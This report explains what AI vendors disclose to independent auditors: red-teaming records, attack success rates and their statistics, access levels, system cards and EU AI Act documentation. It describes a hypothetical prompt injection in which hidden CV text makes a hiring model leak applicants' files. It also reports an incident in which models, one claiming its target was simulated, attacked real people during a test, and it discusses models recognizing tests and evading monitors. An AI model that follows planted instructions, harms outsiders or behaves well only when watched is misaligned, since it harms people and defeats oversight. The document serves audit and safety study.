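# Vendor disclosure for independent AI audits

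## What an independent audit checks and why it depends on the vendor

In an independent audit of an AI system, a party outside the vendor and its customers assesses whether claims about the system are true or whether the system meets a standard. The vendor is the company that develops or sells the system. The deployer is the organization that uses it, such as an employer screening job applicants or a city agency sorting benefit claims. Auditors examine ordinary products for tasks like these as well as frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models.

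The practice is young but already a business. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market for AI assurance, which includes auditing, at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Independent third parties make up a fairly small part of that market. Agreed rules lag behind demand. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, partly to confirm that any slowdown in development is real. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), pointed out that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit.

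*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from more than forty researchers, divides the work into verification and evaluation. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation is measuring or analyzing a system or the organization that runs it. An audit usually needs both, because a vendor can make claims so thin that confirming them achieves nothing. The paper gives the example of a company whose only claim is that "we thought about safety before deploying this system."

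For either task the auditor starts with very little. The vendor has the model, the test records and the staff who know how the product behaves, and the auditor sees only what the vendor hands over or lets the auditor examine. Most of what an auditor asks for falls into five kinds of information: test and red-teaming results, model architecture, explanations of the system's behavior, human oversight and cybersecurity. (Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm.)

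### Who counts as independent

A vendor's own testers know the product best, but outsiders have the least reason to believe them. At a workshop summarized in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, described the usual arrangement: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that companies run internal audits in different ways and rarely tell outsiders the results. Brundage and colleagues also describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product ships on time.

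A customer's own check has a narrower aim. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) classes it as a "second party" audit, in which the buyer, or a firm it hires, typically tests whether the product meets the terms of the contract. A public body might check a product for bias this way before buying it. Such checks are useful, but *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) warns that a customer, like a vendor, may have a conflict of interest about revealing weaknesses.

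Journalists, academics and campaigners often test AI through the public product, without the vendor's help, and have exposed serious faults. But *AI auditing* (2024) notes that people with no formal tie to a company typically struggle to get the information needed for a thorough investigation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) therefore reserves the word "audit" for work with formal access to the system and a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

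Auditing terms have no consistent meaning, which can mislead readers of audit reports. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an "external" auditor is one that the audited organization hires. In *AI auditing*, an auditor with any contract with the audited company is "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) finds that policy proposals use similar language for anything from an audit of one narrow use to a government body that approves models before release. It is safer to ask who chose the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor was free to examine than to rely on these labels. An auditor whom the vendor pays can still meet the definition of independence given above, but the payment is a weakness. Brundage and colleagues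 cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

### From claim to evidence to conclusion

A hypothetical vendor sells software that ranks job applicants. It tells employers that the tool resists manipulation and that a person reviews each rejection.

Neither claim is ready for an audit. An auditor can test "resists manipulation" only once it is narrowed to particular tricks, a particular version of the tool and a definition of a successful attack. Suppose the vendor's testers hid instructions to the model in 500 CVs, in white text that a human reader would miss, and 10 of those CVs rose above the cut-off for an interview. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result under stated conditions, is 10 out of 500, or 2%. The auditor can conclude that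 hidden text of this kind worked 2% of the time on that version with those settings, but not that the tool resists manipulation in general, because nobody tried, for example, CVs that copy phrases from the job advertisement. If the vendor has since replaced the model, the figure may not describe the product on sale.

The claim about human review has a different problem, which is that the vendor doesn't hold most of the evidence for it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates upstream information, which the developer holds about how the system was built, from downstream information about what happens in real use. The organizations that use the system are the ones with access to downstream information, and often nobody collects it. The vendor can show that its software has a review screen, but only the employer's records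 can show whether somebody reads what is on the screen before pressing the button.

To test both claims, the auditor would need something from each of the five kinds of information:

- **Test and red-teaming results:** every manipulation attempt, including the ones that worked, with the rule for scoring success and the version and settings under test.
- **Model architecture:** which model does the ranking, whether the vendor built it or rents it from another company, what filters screen the CVs first, and when any of these last changed.
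- **Explanations of behavior:** the reason that the tool gives the reviewer for a low rank, and evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the rank and is not merely a plausible reason.
- **Human oversight:** who the reviewers are, what they see, how long they spend on a case, whether they have the authority to reverse a rejection and how often they do.
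- **Cybersecurity:** who can change the model, the scores or the logs, and a record of past intrusions. A person who can edit the scores has no need of a clever CV.

The UK government's list of what assurance providers need overlaps heavily with this one. It also includes the requirements that set the limits of the system's intended use, which are easy to forget. A tool that a vendor tested on English-language applications for office jobs may behave differently on other inputs.

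### Disclosure, access and publication

A vendor can give the auditor information (disclosure), let the auditor examine or run the system (access), or tell the public (publication). It can do any one of these without the others, though people often conflate them. The hiring-tool vendor might send the auditor its complete red-teaming log, refuse to let the auditor submit any CVs, and publish a favorable one-page summary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates model access from information about the model for the same reason, and treats the time allowed as a third variable. For example, two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

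Vendors say less when disclosure is treated as publication. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) draws on interviews with companies that sell AI to American public bodies and fill in a fact sheet about their own products. One vendor said "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anything an agency receives can be released under freedom-of-information law. Another would leave its methods off the sheet. Because competitors might read the sheets, these vendors limited what they wrote, and the agency received no more detail than the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties sensitive detail through secure channels. How such channels work and when a trade-secret objection is fair depend on the terms of confidential review.

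### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, the auditor can only put inputs into the system and read the outputs. For the hiring tool, that means submitting CVs and reading the ranks. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible answer. It may also include some activations, which are the values that a neural network's hidden layers (those between input and output) compute for a given input. White-box access gives the auditor the full internals, including the model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. It also lets the auditor train the model further to see what changes.

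The boundaries between access levels are blurry. Brundage and colleagues put a model's written intermediate reasoning under grey-box access in their glossary, but Charnock and colleagues say that black-box evaluators sometimes see it too. Readers therefore learn little about an auditor's access from a report that says only "grey-box".

Even the narrowest of these is useful, since an auditor who can submit CVs no longer depends on the vendor's choice of test cases. But there are far more possible CVs than anyone could try, and the auditor cannot tell from outputs alone whether the model ignored the hidden text or a filter removed it first. A vendor that knows the test cases in advance can also fix the tool's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) raises all of these problems.

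They also name a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data and the findings of internal tests, most of which this report calls disclosure. Their comparison of techniques shows why an auditor wants both disclosure and access to the model. The auditor needs disclosure to learn how the developer gathered its data and designed its tests, because even the full set of model weights does not reveal this. Running even one attack requires access to the model, however complete the documents are.

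### What a vendor could provide

Brundage and colleagues' taxonomy of the sources an auditor might use covers models, systems, governance and operations. They wrote it for frontier developers and excluded companies that only build on other people's models, so the right-hand column below extends the taxonomy by applying it to the invented hiring tool.

| Category | What it includes | Use in auditing the hiring tool |
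|---|---|---|
| System access | Querying the deployed version; versions with few safeguards; further training; activations and weights | Running doctored CVs through the version that employers use |
| System information | System prompts, architecture, training records, earlier versions, test results with prompts and scoring rules, logs | Finding out which version the 2% figure describes |
| Governance and process | Written procedures, board minutes, incident reports, approval emails, signed management statements, staff interviews | Learning who approved release after the red team found a weakness |
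| Operational and contextual | Sitting in on meetings, following a task from start to finish, messages about safety events | Watching a rejection pass from the tool to the reviewer |
| External feedback | User complaints, bug reports, letters from researchers and regulators | Reading complaints from rejected applicants |
| Public information | System cards (a vendor's published reports on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards), regulatory filings, press coverage | Recording exactly what the vendor claimed |

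Only the information in the last row is public. Brundage and colleagues argue that it cannot support well-founded trust in frontier systems, even if companies publish much more of it. Some details should stay confidential, since a full account of a safeguard could help people break it. Much of the rest takes expert judgment to interpret. Companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a test, or enough to tell whether they softened or withheld bad results. The riskiest system may also not be the public one, because a developer can run a model only inside the company or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. As of December 2025, they found, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They propose an approach from financial auditing, in which an independent expert reads the private records and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

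Some of the authors work at organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the answer. The argument about confidentiality holds regardless, and it is not an argument against publication. The authors want more publication, partly because a public claim gives an auditor something definite to check.

### Why documents are not enough

Private documents solve the confidentiality problem, but the vendor still wrote them and chose which to send. Even an honest selection can mislead. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is right about the thing examined but wrong about the larger risk. For example, the hiring-tool vendor could hand over an accurate report on its standard product while its largest customer runs a special version with the filter switched off. Similarly, a written rule that a person must review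 each rejection does not prove that anyone follows it.

An auditor can check what the vendor provides by rerunning a sample of its tests, picking log entries at random instead of accepting a prepared set, and comparing the vendor's private statements with its public ones to look for gaps. If the vendor refuses a request without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as they say other kinds of assurance already do. At the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit supports, the auditor still takes the vendor's statements largely at face value.

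Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." That is too strong as a general rule, since a raw test log can settle a narrow question without an interview. But he is surely right when an auditor is checking the claim about human review, because the quickest way to learn how reviewers treat rejections is to ask them, preferably without a manager in the room.

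Sometimes the vendor cannot produce the evidence. The UK government notes that firms may have no established practice for recording information about their systems. *Disclosure or Marketing?* reports that vendors who build on another company's model say they often cannot see its training data or internals, even when an agency asks. If the hiring tool runs on such a model, the auditor has to request some of the evidence from the other company, which may have no obligation to provide it. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model.

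## Test and red-teaming results

When the hiring-tool vendor reports that hidden text fooled its software in 2% of attempts, an auditor needs the test records. Without them, nobody outside the company can repeat the test or tell whether it was hard. An auditor needs the same records when a frontier developer states that its model refused every request for help with a weapon.

Vendors mostly report results from benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts that testers run and score the same way each time. Red-teamers can change their approach as they go, so the result depends heavily on who attacked and how long they kept trying. With chatbots and similar models, they often look for a jailbreak, a technique for getting past the model's safeguards. Results from attempts to break into the vendor's own computers belong with the cybersecurity evidence.

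### What the record should contain

The right-hand column of this table applies each part of a full record to the hiring tool.

| Part of the record | What the vendor should state | What it settles for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do | Whether the imagined cheat can only edit a CV or can also see the scores |
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Whether employers still use the version under test |
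| Safeguards | Which filters, refusals and monitors were on | Whether the filter for hidden text was running |
| Prompts and tools | The full inputs, and any software that the testers or the model could use | What the 500 CVs looked like |
| Testers | Their skill, instructions and hours | Whether two recruiters spent an afternoon on it or a security team spent a month |
| Attempts | The number of different attacks, the repeats of each and the rule for stopping | Whether there were 500 different CVs or 50 that the testers sent ten times each |
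| Grading rule | What counted as success, and who or what decided | Whether a CV had to rise one place or cross the interview cut-off |
| Transcripts | Every input, output and action | Whether the 10 successful CVs rose because of the hidden text |
| Failed and abandoned tests | Every test that began, and why any of them stopped early | Whether the team dropped another trick because it worked too well |
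| Fixes and retests | What changed, and how the old attacks and new ones fared afterwards | Whether the same 10 CVs still rise |

The entry on testers is easy to leave out, but it can change what a result means. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) described tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, whose experts eventually broke the safeguards of every frontier system they tried. The time this took varied between systems, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours to break, while those on other harmful content took 10 minutes. A team that stopped after an hour would have reported that the seven-hour model's safeguards held.

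Vendors also decide what counts as a success. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks by rubrics they mostly don't publish, and that a flaw in one company's top category might hardly count at another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and says developers dispute severity there too. Developers have a reason to grade low because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. An auditor with the transcripts can regrade a random sample, including attempts the vendor marked as failures.

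Full transcripts, unlike a table of scores, also let people check for problems that nobody was looking for during the test. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and it searched its stored transcripts for other cases. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

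After a fix, the vendor should rerun the attacks that worked and then try new variations, because a fix that only blocks the old prompts would pass the rerun.

### STREAM, audit cards and the EU AI Act

No existing template covers the whole record. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its checklist covers the threat, the number of questions, the grading, the exact model version, the active safeguards and the number of runs. It also calls for a comparison with human experts and a statement of which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability.

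The item on safeguards matters because a model that scores low on such a benchmark may lack the knowledge, or may have it and refuse to share it. If it refused, anyone with a working jailbreak can still get the knowledge. An auditor therefore needs one set of results with the safeguards off, to measure the model's ability, and another with them on, to measure the protection.

STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming, so it has no entry for the attackers' skill or the hours they spent. It requires only one example question and answer, though an auditor would want all of them, and it doesn't require a list of abandoned tests. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test. A vendor could therefore fill in every item for a poor benchmark.

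*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a document that describes the circumstances of an evaluation. It has six parts: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The writer must also justify the methods and state the assumptions and limitations. Usefully, the card also states when the findings go out of date, for example after further training of the model. The card is strong on time, money and conflicts of interest, on which STREAM has little, but it refers readers to other guides for technical detail.

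The EU AI Act requires rawer evidence about some ordinary products than about frontier models. Point 2(g) of Annex IV applies to high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants. The provider must describe the testing procedures, data and metrics, and must include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Section 2 of Annex XI, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and their results and, where applicable, of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. It doesn't mention logs or transcripts, so a developer could describe its red-teaming program at length without giving an auditor the records needed to check individual attempts.

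### When attack success rates are comparable

Attack success rates for two versions of a system can be compared only if they describe comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. Vendors often cite a falling rate as proof that a new version is safer, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are unsound. They found, in well-cited jailbreaking research, the equivalent of comparing the share of patients alive three years after an old treatment with the share alive two years after a new one.

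Reported success rates often differ because testers handle repeated tries differently. Some testers give the model one chance to answer each forbidden request, while others collect many answers and count a success if any of them is harmful. If each try has a 1% chance of working, testers will report a rate of about 1% with one try per request and about 39% with 50 tries, for the same system.

Settings can have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of success came to vary much more from prompt to prompt. Results also depend on the grader, which in some studies is a program that searches the answer for certain phrases and in others is a second AI model. Either can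 give a different result from an expert's judgment of whether an answer was harmful.

### A worked example: 300 attempts and no success

Suppose the hiring-tool vendor adds a new filter. Its testers then make 300 independent attempts with hidden text, and none succeeds. If the true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A higher rate would very probably have produced at least one success, so 1% is the "95% upper bound" on the rate. The true rate may be much lower. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 as the minimum number of trials without a success needed for a 1% bound.

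A 1% chance of success per attempt may be acceptable when each applicant sends one CV, but it is worse when somebody can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A business that doctors CVs for hundreds of clients could make that many attempts in a week. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has at most a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, the testers would need roughly 30,000 attempts without a success.

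Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but in practice they often aren't. Suppose the testers wrote 10 versions of the hidden text and sent each one 30 times. If each version either always works or always fails, the 300 attempts provide no more information than 10 would, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This estimate can be too high or too low. A 1% average could mean that one type of forbidden request in a hundred always works and the others never do. An attacker who wants one particular thing then has a 1% chance, however often they repeat the request. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, may do better than 63%. The record should therefore separate the number of different attacks from the number of repeats.

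Neither figure applies to a new kind of attack, such as copying phrases from the job advertisement. That attack might work nine times out of ten on the same version of the tool, and another 10,000 attempts with hidden text would not reveal it. According to Kaur, this is because the rate depends on the model, the method of attack, the scoring rule, the threat and how testers choose their cases.

Kaur also shows that a good attack provides more evidence than a long list of prompts. If an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failure raises the odds that the system is safe ninefold. Kaur calculates that a benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But an attack that works 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence when it fails. If a vendor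 discloses only the success rate of its attacks, the auditor can't tell which kind it used and should ask how the same attacks fared on other systems.

Kaur checked eight sets of tests and concluded that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. In Kaur's calculation, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response only about double the odds that a harm occurs at a rate of 1 in 140,000 rather than 1 in 70,000, and they shift the odds less for rarer harms. The calculation assumes a fixed benchmark with independent prompts. Kaur thinks the most important open question is how good skilled, adaptive attackers are at finding rare harms.

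### Selective reporting and weak effort

An auditor can reach the wrong conclusion from a record that is accurate in every detail. Suppose that attacks succeed 1% of the time and the vendor runs five separate campaigns of 100 attempts each. Each campaign has a 37% chance of producing no successes, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five will have none, and the vendor could send the auditor only that one.

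McCaslin and colleagues describe other ways to present results selectively. Some companies have reported only tests with the safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. In tests of general ability, some have tried several variants of a model on a benchmark or compared their own model with a competitor's outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues see a risk that companies will do the same in safety testing. They point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

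The best protection against omitted tests is a dated list of every test the vendor began. The auditor can compare it with the system's usage logs, where a test campaign missing from the list should show up as unexplained traffic. It also helps if the vendor wrote down beforehand which result would change its mind. Charnock and colleagues include statements about conflicting internal results in the minimum disclosure for outside evaluators, and put red-teaming transcripts and full internal reports at the comprehensive end of their scale.

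Weak testing effort is harder to spot because the vendor may not be hiding anything. "Elicitation" is the work of drawing out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts, more tools or more time. If testers do too little of it, their results reflect their own effort more than the model's ability.

The format of a test can also hide an ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder form in which the models had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder form publicly only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was hardly concealing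 the difference. Still, a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

### Models that recognize tests

Some models notice that they are in a test, which can bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt, which makes it look worse than it is. A model that realizes someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. Auditors therefore need separate figures for these two kinds of recognition.

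The best evidence on this comes from an accident during a cybersecurity exercise that UK AISI ran 122 times with several models in July 2026. AISI had left internet access on and turned off some safety filters. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 for its own model, Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer unconnected with the exercise, while stating that this person was simulated.

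AISI had the transcript, so its researchers could go back to a point just before the attack and change what the model knew. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They ran each version 25 times, with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

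The researchers also asked the model directly. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. An auditor who saw only these answers would have expected the model to stop. The gap between answers and actions was smaller when the question was whether the maintainer was real, and only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models showed it clearly.

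The transcripts also show how Mythos 5 reached its conclusion. In the summary it kept of its own work, it used words such as "persona" for real people. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it sometimes argued that the date, 2026, was a sign of a fake environment, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of bad argument like this one, and every one they observed favored continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards it, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

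They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 carried an attack through to the final stage in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs. Judged by these results alone, Anthropic had nearly solved the problem within months.

The rates of test recognition make this much less certain. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this possibility far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on a real network.

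Readers need transcripts to interpret test scores, even a score of zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles, not harm to anyone, so it might have gone further with fewer obstacles. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8%, but 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text it could process before the test was due to end, so longer tests might have produced a higher score.

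The study has weaknesses. The scenarios were all cybersecurity exercises, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior. Opus 5, an Anthropic model, played the simulated environment in the 100 scenarios and classified all the results, including those of other Anthropic models. For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the runs used to calculate the attack rates recorded only a summary of the reasoning. To study the full reasoning, the researchers did 100 more runs that recorded it. A vendor should state whether its transcripts contain the full reasoning or a summary.

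The case for disclosing transcripts and recognition rates along with the scores still holds, since AISI could not have found either problem from the scores. A vendor's assurance that its own monitoring found nothing is a poor substitute. Anthropic thinks its monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a similar incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. Transcripts may also become less useful with time. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

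### What system cards disclose and omit

Published reports omit much of the full record. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM's 23 criteria: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. All three reports lacked example questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would prove their conclusions wrong.

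Individual tests were documented less fully than those totals suggest. For their best-documented tests, the reports at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could not tell how it performed relative to human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

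All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the companies were not trying to satisfy it, and newer reports may do better. The scoring also involved judgment, although two analysts assessed most tests independently and the companies had a chance to object. STREAM excludes red-teaming, so the counts do not show how well the companies documented it.

Staufer and colleagues scored a wider range of material, 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 by developers and outside groups, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for describing how, but only 0.35 for the access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 for who chose and paid them. Scores varied widely even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 overall. An auditor who relies on earlier evaluations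 therefore often won't know whether the evaluators had a day or a month, or whether they could turn the safeguards off.

The evidence on red-teaming is thinner. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes many campaigns as closed exercises that leave only terse summaries in system cards, so outsiders have little or no chance of reproducing them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 publications, 38 on red-teaming by people and 190 on automated methods. Some included the testers' complete instructions, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some didn't describe them at all. The instructions matter because testers told to look for bomb recipes may never try to extract private data.

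### Whether detailed results help attackers

Vendors have a reasonable objection to publishing all this, because a record of successful attacks also shows readers how to carry them out. A jailbreak that works on many topics is dangerous until the developer fixes it, and it may still work on other companies' models after that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more openness, but they agree that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media isn't safe.

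An auditor can receive the record in confidence, however. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met when a company did this. Much of the record isn't sensitive anyway, because an attacker gains little from learning how many attempts the testers made, how long they spent or how many tests they abandoned.

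Confidential disclosure still carries some risk, since each extra person who has a working jailbreak could leak it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the vendor's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor should be able to check an attack success rate this way without taking any prompts away, by reading a random sample of attempts and watching the vendor rerun them.

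Safety explains only part of the secrecy. Anthropic's reward program for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to reveal flaws without the company's consent, even flaws it has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks lets researchers report a flaw to other affected companies, and publish it once they and Anthropic have agreed on the timing.

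## Model architecture, training and the version under audit

A test result applies to the system that was tested, so even an auditor with a complete red-teaming record needs to find out which system the testers attacked and whether customers use the same one. In the narrow sense, "architecture" means the design of the neural network: its type, its number of parameters (mostly weights) and how its layers connect. The auditor also needs to know how the developer trained the network and what software surrounds it, because that software determines what input the model receives and what effects its output can have.

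### What the documentation should cover

Two lists in the EU AI Act can serve as a starting point. Points 2(a) to 2(d) of Annex IV cover how a provider built a high-risk system, and Annex XI covers general-purpose models. The table applies both lists to the hiring tool. The system prompt in the table means the standing instructions the model receives with every input. Retrieval means looking up documents and adding them to the input, and tools are functions the model can call, such as sending an email.

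| Item | Question it answers for the hiring tool | Annex IV | Annex XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and size of model | Can it follow instructions hidden in a CV, or is it a simple scoring formula that cannot? | 2(b): general logic and key design choices | Architecture and number of parameters |
| Training stages and objectives | Did the vendor train it to predict who got hired, or who did the job well? | 2(a): development steps; 2(b): what the system optimizes for | Training methods, design choices and what the model optimizes for |
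| Origin of the data | Whose CVs did it learn from, and who labeled them? | 2(d): provenance, selection, labeling and cleaning | Type, provenance and curation of data |
| Other companies' components | Whose model is underneath, and what did the vendor change? | 2(a): use of third-party pre-trained systems | No separate item |
| System prompt and retrieval | What does the model read besides the CV? | 2(c): how software components feed into each other | System architecture, where applicable, for models with systemic risk only |
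| Tools, filters and permissions | What can the model change, and what would stop it? | 2(c), in general terms | As in the row above |

The training objective can matter more than the size of the model. If the vendor trained the tool to predict which applicants past managers hired, it will repeat those managers' preferences even when it works as intended. Red-teamers looking for tricks and malfunctions could easily miss this. Point 2(b) also requires the provider to state its assumptions about the people it intends the system to be used on, so the auditor can compare those assumptions with the actual applicants.

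Annex XI is looser because developers must supply its contents "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which leaves room to write very little. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they must provide the file to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, so an independent auditor has to obtain it by agreement with the developer.

Neither annex explicitly mentions system prompts or permissions. An auditor should therefore ask separately for the full system prompt, the sources that retrieval draws on, the filter settings and a list of tools with their permissions, all with dates. Charnock and colleagues argue that details of training data, deployment settings and safeguards help outside evaluators interpret their results and find blind spots.

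### One model in two configurations

Suppose the hiring tool's model reads one CV at a time, returns a score and cannot call other tools. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV can at worst raise their own rank, which is unfair to other applicants but doesn't expose their data. An auditor might reasonably find the tool safe enough to use if a person reads every CV on the shortlist.

The vendor then lets the model open any applicant's file and send emails so that it can arrange interviews, without changing its weights. An applicant now hides a different instruction in a CV, telling the model to email the files of the ten highest-ranked applicants to an outside address. The model reads the instruction as part of the CV, opens the files and sends them. This data breach results from the same weakness that previously led to an undeserved interview.

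The earlier tests could not have revealed the problem because the model had no email function to call and the testers counted only changes in rank.

Narrower permissions would remove most of the danger without retraining. The vendor could restrict the email function to sending a fixed invitation to the applicant whose CV the model is reading, and block access to other files. The model might still follow the hidden text, but the software would block the request, so the auditor needs to know which permissions the software enforces. A line in the system prompt telling the model not to share files is much weaker protection, since the hidden text may cause the model to ignore it.

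Internet access made a similar difference in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 exercise. On a sealed network, the same attacks could have reached only simulated targets.

### When the vendor builds on another company's model

A vendor that rents or downloads its model may be unable to answer several of the questions in the table. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, notes that the provider of a system and the provider of its model can be different companies, and that both have duties. The AI Act requires the model provider to share information because companies further down the chain need to understand the model to build it into their products and meet their own legal obligations (Recital 101).

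Annex XII sets out the minimum that the supplier must pass on:

- the tasks that the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into and the acceptable-use policy
- the release date, methods of distribution and license
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model, how it interacts with outside hardware and software, and relevant software versions
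- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the supplier curated it, where applicable

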